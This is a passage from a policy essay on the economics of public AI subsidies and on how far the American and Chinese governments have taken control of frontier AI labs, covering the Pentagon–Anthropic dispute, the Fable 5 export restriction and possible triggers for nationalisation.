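The Manhattan Project paid for work that no company would have done at the time, but companies are already investing heavily in AI. Chan and colleagues note that frontier AI companies are investing more, as a share of American GDP, than the United States spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon programme combined. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) gives a forecast of nearly $600 billion of AI investment in the United States in 2026, or roughly 2% of GDP. By a common estimate, the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their most expensive years.

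Public subsidies may have low additionality, meaning that they pay for things private money would have produced without them. A lab may accept a subsidy for a data centre it was going to build anyway. Public money may also bid up the price of scarce chips instead of increasing their number.

In the invented example, if half of the subsidy only replaces private money, its benefit and its added accident risk both halve, but the government still pays the full $100 billion. A rival's response is worse for the country than wasted money, because it can cancel the gain in the chance of winning without cancelling the danger:

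| What happens to the $100 billion | Expected gain from winning | Expected harm from accidents | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it is additional | $400 billion | $200 billion | +$100 billion |
| Half replaces private money | $200 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| Four-fifths replaces private money | $80 billion | $40 billion | −$60 billion |
| All is additional, but the rival cancels half the gain | $200 billion | $200 billion | −$100 billion |
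| All is additional, but the rival cancels the whole gain | 0 | $200 billion | −$300 billion |

The last two rows are too favourable because they omit the risk that the rival adds by hurrying. They also assume that the rival is already racing, which Rendall and colleagues doubt is true of China.

A rough calculation with real figures also suggests that subsidies would have a small effect on the American lead over China. A programme as large as the Manhattan Project at its peak, relative to GDP, would now cost about $125 billion a year, or about a fifth of current American AI investment. If it raised American compute by a fifth, the Institute for Progress's rule of thumb implies that the lead would grow by a little less than a month. If half of the money replaced private spending, the lead would grow by two weeks.

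China could undo this by raising its own compute by the same percentage. It would gain far more by adding the same amount of compute as the United States, because it starts with much less. If the United States has nine times as much compute as China and both add a fifth of the American total, the ratio falls to about 3.9. By the same rule, the American lead would shrink from about ten months to about six. Export controls prevent this for now, so they matter more to the lead than a subsidy would. The Commission's 2026 report likewise attributes the gap in computing power mainly to the controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026).

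A programme that funded only neglected research might add more than these totals suggest, because much private investment pays for data centres that serve customers. Private investment could also fall sharply. But the Commission proposed paying leading companies to do faster what they were already trying to do.

### What governments have funded, and why

The programme closest in name to the Commission's proposal is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it to the Manhattan Project and describes a race for technological dominance. But the Genesis Mission aims to speed up science by combining the Energy Department's supercomputers and data in a platform for AI-assisted research, and is not a crash programme to build AGI. An executive order also can't appropriate money, and Congress passed no major AI law in 2025, as American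 Action Forum's *The Next Phase of AI* notes.

The government has also bought shares in companies, mostly on grounds of national security and international competition. The Congressional Research Service lists an $8.9 billion investment in Intel, the American chipmaker, and smaller planned or completed investments in other chip companies and in quantum computing. The Intel deal involved little new money, because most of the $8.9 billion came from grants the government had already awarded to the company.

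In June 2026 Trump began to discuss stakes in AI companies for a different reason. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "create almost a partnership with the American public". He planned to ask 12 to 15 executives about "giving back something to the public". In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had offered the government 5% of its shares, worth about $42.6 billion at the company's latest valuation, or about $125 per American. A Senate bill would go much further by requiring certain AI companies to transfer half of their equity to a public fund with voting rights and board seats.

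Giving shares to the state is the reverse of a subsidy, since value passes from the company to the public. It does not make American AI develop faster, and it might slow development by making private investors less willing to fund new data centres.

*Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes a third motive, common outside the two leading countries. Governments do not want their economies and public services to depend entirely on private or foreign AI.

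| Scheme | Form | Main justification |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | Public supercomputers and data for research | Rivalry |
| US stake in Intel | $8.9 billion for shares | Rivalry and national security |
| Trump's proposed stakes in AI companies | Shares for the government or the public | Sharing the gains |
| OpenAI's reported offer | 5% of the company | Sharing the gains and easing political pressure |
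| IndiaAI Mission | Public compute and funding, with a possible small stake in the company Sarvam AI | Independence and a return on public support |
| EU "AI factories" and "gigafactories" | Public and private capital for computing centres | Independence |
| UK sovereign AI fund | £500 million for start-ups | Independence |
| Gulf states' AI investments | Sovereign wealth funds | Independence |

Countries can want independence without believing in a fast takeoff, and few of them could expect to win one. The British fund might help some British companies, but it could not put Britain ahead of OpenAI, because its roughly $675 million equals about ten hours of American AI investment at the 2026 rate.

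China's government has invested in AI companies for more than a decade, and often gets a say in their decisions in return. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that received both government and private venture capital. The government invested first in 71% of them. Its money may have persuaded private investors to follow, in which case it added more to total investment than it appears to. But officials may also have picked companies that private investors would soon have backed anyway.

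### Shareholder, regulator and rescuer

A government that owns part of an AI company profits when the company grows, so it has a reason not to restrain the company. Suppose a safety rule delayed OpenAI's next model and reduced the company's value by a tenth. A government with 5% of the shares would lose about $4 billion, and one with 50% about $43 billion. Similarly, Nvidia and AMD reportedly got permission to export chips to China after agreeing to share the revenue with the American government, which now earns money from sales that may help its rival.

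Kalash thinks a small public stake could make AI companies more legitimate, but warns that the companies might use it to gain "political indulgence". The state would be their shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once. Kalash would put the shares in a separate fund with few or no voting rights, outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The companies would get no special treatment in public contracts, antitrust cases or lawsuits. These rules would help with a 5% stake, though a government under pressure could change them.

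Techdirt is more hostile to the proposed stakes, which it sees as a president demanding a cut from companies that fear he will attack them. It also asks what would happen to the public's share if AI valuations fell. The objection about presidential pressure applies to subsidies too, because when officials negotiate with one company at a time, a lab's success may depend as much on its relations with the president as on its research. An open competition for grants would reduce that danger but would probably be too slow for a race in which months matter.

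A fall in valuations is a real possibility. In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that the financing of AI had become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. Milliken and Seers, in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, reported that the large cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of bonds that year. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that this was more than twice the previous year's total and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Chipmakers and data-centre operators were borrowing too, and the whole sector was raising more than the British government.

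The companies have also made commitments that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. Business Standard's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* puts the large cloud companies' total exposure at more than $4 trillion. It also reports the Bank's concern that these arrangements could come under strain if investors expected less revenue from AI. Worries about AI companies had already pushed major share indices down by 4% to 6% in three months, though The Business Times reports that the effect on other markets had so far been limited.

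The Bank's warning was about private finance, but it also matters for public subsidies. If a government says that national survival depends on its AI companies, lenders may assume that it will rescue them. If they do, they will lend more cheaply and take larger risks, and taxpayers will carry some of those risks without having agreed to a subsidy. If the government bought shares in the companies, it would strengthen lenders' expectation of a rescue.

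A crash would also reverse the argument about additionality. While investors are spending $600 billion a year, public money mostly adds to a boom. If they withdrew, public money might be the only thing keeping a frontier project going, but it would also look most like a bailout. The government could preserve what was useful without rescuing shareholders. It could let a company fail and then buy its chips or data centres cheaply, hire its researchers, or pay only for the services that hospitals and the armed forces already used. Kalash also suggests that governments negotiate protections before giving support, such as a right to buy shares at a fixed price and guaranteed continuity for public services.

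### Spending that doesn't depend on a fast takeoff

If takeoff is slow, governments have little reason to pay frontier labs to train larger models sooner. A few months' lead would rarely be decisive, and companies would have time to raise the money themselves. Spending on security, energy, safety research and public compute can still be worthwhile, because it has benefits that do not depend on winning the race.

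Governments have a strong reason to subsidise security at AI companies. If a foreign spy steals a company's model weights, the company loses part of its business, but its country may also lose a military or economic advantage. Companies don't bear that wider loss, so they tend to spend too little on protection. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers that companies can't find out. A government could share that knowledge and pay for defences that go beyond ordinary commercial needs, while requiring companies to pay for the basics. Better security would be useful however fast AI progresses, although it might also make a race more attractive.

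Power lines and generating capacity can serve homes and factories if AI companies need less electricity than they expect. But technology companies can afford their own power, so a subsidy for a plant that supplies a single data centre would add little. Public money makes more sense for transmission lines that many customers share. Faster permits, as Helberg suggested, may achieve more than either subsidy.

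**Safety research** reduces the expected harm from accidents instead of increasing it. With the invented figure of $200 trillion for the harm from an accident, a $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it cut the chance of an accident by 0.005 percentage points. The United States would benefit if China copied the results. Chan and colleagues suggest prizes, tax incentives, grants of compute and promises to buy a product once someone has developed it. They also want governments to fund independent measurement of AI progress, ways to verify international agreements, and medical defences against biological attacks. If superintelligence turned out to be distant, the expected harm would be smaller, but better tests and more reliable systems would still be useful.

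Publicly funded compute is easiest to justify for universities, small companies and independent testers, which do useful work but can't outbid frontier labs for chips, and harder to justify if those labs end up using it. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a government that is unsure how fast AI will progress should rent them or buy them in stages.

In a slow takeoff, helping ordinary companies use AI might matter more than any of this for competition with China. The Commission's own researchers have moved toward this view. *Two Loops* (2026), a Commission working paper, argues that China could gain an advantage by using open models across its factories and collecting the resulting data, even if it remained short of chips for training. A programme that spent all its money on reaching AGI first would do nothing to counter that advantage.

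## How much control have the American and Chinese governments taken so far?

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has taken ownership of a frontier lab. The American government has barred one company from military work and briefly forced it to withdraw its best models. But the government has less right to know what the labs are training than it had in 2024. China's government controls its AI companies more closely.

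The American measures gave the state different powers, mostly for reasons other than a race to superintelligence:

| Measure | Power | Legal basis | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rules, October 2023 | To learn about large training runs, security and test results | Defense Production Act | Safety and national defence |
| Exclusion of Anthropic, February and March 2026 | To bar a supplier from defence work | Two supply-chain laws | Military need |
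| Executive order, June 2026 | To test models up to 30 days early, if the company agrees | No new law | Cybersecurity |
| Fable 5 restriction, June 2026 | To stop foreigners using a model | Export-control law | Cybersecurity, including misuse by Chinese and Russian military intelligence |
| Blackburn's draft bill, March 2026 | None yet, but officials would study nationalisation | Congress would have to pass it | Loss of control and misuse by adversaries |

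### The Defense Production Act and the 2023 reporting rules

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others and direct scarce materials to defence needs. The president can also pay companies to expand production, and can require them to answer questions about their industry.

None of these powers lets the government take a company from its owners. In 2025 the Pentagon used the Act to buy shares in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company, but the company had agreed to sell them. The original Act also allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Federal regulations also let a supplier refuse a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale.

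President Biden used the Act only to collect information. His October 2023 order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than developers had used for any publicly known model. Companies had to describe how they protected the training run and the model's weights, and hand over the results of safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The smallest cluster covered could in theory train a reportable model in under 12 days.

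President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, as the law firm Linklaters notes.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

By 2025 Anthropic had clearance for top-secret work, an agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, and special versions of its Claude models for national security users. That autumn the Pentagon told the company to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law was out of date on what AI could do for surveillance.

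On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Anthropic is a danger and the second that it is indispensable. Judge Rita Lin later cited the contradiction as evidence that the Pentagon did not really fear sabotage.

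Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to force a lab to remove a restriction. Anthropic could have argued that the restrictions were part of its regular terms of sale, and that it did not sell a version of Claude without them.

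The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a risk under two laws, and the courts disagreed about the designations. In August, Judge Lin struck down the one made under the narrower law, which covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand.

A month later, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind it covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

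The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. In October the company asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

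Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), arguing that the military can't plan around a supplier of critical technology that reserves control over lawful uses. That would be a serious problem if the Pentagon had only one supplier, but Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best test so far of whether the American government can direct a frontier lab. The government could exclude Anthropic, but it did not get the unrestricted model it asked for. The threat of exclusion may matter more to other companies, because Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow any lawful use. The Pentagon's stated reason throughout was military need, and neither side's case depended on a fast takeoff.

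### Early access and the Fable 5 restriction

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites companies to let the government test their most capable models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Companies can give the government access for up to 30 days before they offer a model to other trusted partners, and officials help choose those partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence for releasing models.

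Its main stated purpose is cybersecurity. Its other stated aims are to protect American technology from theft and extend the country's "global AI dominance". The White House had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), that draft allowed up to 90 days of access, but some in the industry wanted 14 days.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration showed it could go much further without a company's consent. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

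The US government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had uncovered only a few minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also had a commercial interest in getting its product back on sale.

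The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department treated remote use of a model as an export, although its own published opinions had said for years that using software over the internet was not one. The department relied partly on a rule against helping military intelligence services in rival countries such as China and Russia, but applied the restriction to every foreigner. One of Anthropic's customers sued, but the department lifted the controls at the end of June, so the courts may never decide whether they were lawful.

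Access returned after about two and a half weeks of negotiations. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic agreed to add new safeguards against such techniques, and GovCon Wire reports that the company also promised the government access to models before release. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, said companies now knew there were "tools at our disposal" if they didn't use the voluntary route. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler also said other departments had not formally reviewed the decision. A company that knows access to its main product can be cut off this way will find it hard to decline a voluntary test.

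The restriction initially covered Anthropic's own foreign employees too. If a lab depended on its best model for research, such a restriction might slow work on its next model as well as stop sales. This is the closest the American government has come to controlling AI development, and it happened almost by accident, through an export law that would not have applied to American staff using the same model. The June order doesn't cover that internal use either, since companies don't have to tell the government about models they use only internally.

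### A draft bill and a task force

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. It incorporates the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. If superintelligence seemed likely, officials would have to draw up options for controlling it, including "potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

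The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act considers nationalisation in case of superintelligence, though it would not itself nationalise anything. This brings it closer to the takeoff argument than any measure already taken. A supporter quoted in *What They Are Saying*, from Senator Blackburn's office, defends the bill as a response to superintelligence, loss of control and adversaries turning AI into a weapon. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects that the bill as a whole would undermine American technological leadership, partly by restricting the use of copyrighted training data. If so, the bill might make America less likely to build superintelligence first.

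On 4 October 2026, Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, which suggests a focus on national security. A task force can coordinate agencies' existing powers, but giving them new ones would take an act of Congress.

### What a takeover would require

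A president who tried to seize an AI lab without authorization from Congress would probably lose in court. In April 1952, President Truman took over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Within two months, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no such power, and the companies got their mills back.

Congress could authorise a takeover, but the government would have to pay for it. Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). OpenAI's reported offer of 5% of its shares implies a value of about $850 billion. Buying both companies at those prices would cost about $2.6 trillion, more than a third of what the federal government spends in a year. The government would also need data centres, because the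 labs rent much of their computing power from cloud companies.

The government couldn't force the staff to stay, either. About 700 employees threatened to leave OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. In the Pentagon case, some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. Staff might be more willing to work for the government during a war or after a disaster.

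The Cairo Review also lists unresolved questions about liability, patents and antitrust. It concludes that the United States is more likely to treat labs like arms manufacturers, which stay privately owned but depend on the state and give it priority in a crisis. Events in 2026 mostly support that conclusion, except that the Pentagon has so far pushed away one of the best labs.

### How China steers its companies

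Beijing has less need to seize a lab because it has many other ways to influence one. Since August 2023, China has required companies to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Washington has no compulsory equivalent. However, the Chinese rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally, so an intelligence explosion inside a lab could escape this kind of review in either country.

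The Cairo Review describes other ways the Chinese state can influence AI labs. Ministries and state-owned companies are major customers, so they can reward labs that follow official priorities. The current five-year plan provides for the state to buy and lease compute, evaluate models and coordinate the use of data centres across the country. Since advanced chips are scarce in China, a lab has good reason to please whoever allocates them. The Communist Party can also give instructions through its own channels without passing a law. Outsiders rarely see these instructions, so it is hard to tell how often the Party gives them or how much the companies resist.

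The Chinese government can block a large company's plans without owning it. In November 2020, regulators halted a share sale of more than $34 billion by Ant Group, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. Both companies remained privately owned, but investors learned how quickly official policy could change.

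Seizing a leading lab could hurt Chinese AI. The Cairo Review argues that the industry depends on young engineers, commercial customers, open research and fierce competition between companies. A state-owned lab might get more chips but lose its best researchers, or spend its time reporting to officials instead of trying new ideas. Chinese policy documents suggest that the government understands this, since they emphasise higher pay, freedom to change jobs and support for private companies. In a fast takeoff, even a few months of disruption could set China back more than the extra control would help it.

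On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, the controls would apply to companies that deploy restricted models abroad, but not to foreigners who use a model through a website or an app. The draft exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse and most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* says that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

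The draft would give Beijing more power to keep a future breakthrough in China, while leaving most of today's open models unrestricted. Unlike the Fable 5 restriction, it would not cover foreigners using a model over the internet.

The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would consider harsher measures if a vital lab resisted guidance, if AI caused a serious incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. An American breakthrough could have the same effect if Beijing thought private companies were failing to respond. Even then, officials would probably begin with tighter licences and direct control of compute. The argument is plausible, but it assumes they would still have time to act in stages.

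### Aschenbrenner's forecasts so far

*Situational Awareness* forecast a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, so its main deadline has not passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), which checked the forecasts against events up to 21 May 2026, found that the technical forecasts had done well but most of the political ones had not. The leading labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and democracies had not formed a coalition to build AGI.

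Aschenbrenner expected the government to guard the technology more closely, but on some points American policy moved the other way. Trump dropped a planned system of worldwide controls on chips and model weights in May 2025, and in December he said that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China if the American government got a quarter of the revenue. The administration also approved the export of 70,000 advanced chips to companies in the Gulf, where Aschenbrenner had warned against building vital data centres.

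He was more accurate about the labs' military role. The labs now hold defence contracts, their models run on classified networks, and Anthropic engineers have reportedly worked inside the National Security Agency. The measures of June 2026 came after that check, and they fit his forecast that officials would act late and in a hurry once AI alarmed them. The government had abandoned compulsory reporting in January 2025, and 17 months later it made a company withdraw a model used by hundreds of millions of people.

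Still, stopping a release takes much less control than running a research project. For Aschenbrenner's forecast to come true by the end of 2028, the government would have to take charge of the most important research within about two years. That looks unlikely at the pace of 2026, but his forecast always depended on a shock that would speed up government intervention.

### What could push Washington further

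The Cairo Review names four events that could lead to much tighter control, or even a takeover.

A model could develop a dangerous new capability by crossing a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, strategic planning or independent research. This has partly happened, since models can now break into hardened test networks without human help. The government responded with voluntary testing and a short restriction, so a dangerous ability in one field is evidently not enough to prompt stronger intervention. An AI that could run its own research might be enough, but officials would have to recognise that ability first.

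**Loss of visibility** may be the most likely of the four in a fast takeoff. Officials might learn about a major training run or a jump in ability only afterward, because the labs use their best models internally first and no longer have to report large training runs to the federal government.

The armed forces could also come to depend on a model they can't replace. The state would then demand guaranteed access and the power to override the company. In 2026 the Pentagon could drop Claude because other labs were willing to supply models, but it still allowed 180 days for the removal. Competition between labs therefore protects them from a takeover. If an intelligence explosion left one company far ahead, that protection would disappear, and the government would find it much harder to settle a dispute like the one with Anthropic by changing suppliers.

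Finally, a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival had put frontier AI to military use, could lead the American government to take more control. The one partial precedent offers little evidence for this. In January 2025 a new model from DeepSeek wiped almost $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in a day, yet the government did not take over any labs and later allowed more chip sales to China. But a Chinese lead in AI research would be more alarming than a cheap model that was nearly as good as America's.

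Either government could also provide the shock that prompts the other to intervene. The Cairo Review reports that Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon dispute as proof that Washington won't let a company's values limit the military. American analysts often regard China's labs as effectively state-owned. If either government tightened its control for domestic reasons, the other might think it was preparing for a race. Sudden restrictions also have a commercial cost, because a foreign company that lost access to Fable 5 overnight has a reason to try a Chinese open-weight model, which Washington can't switch off.
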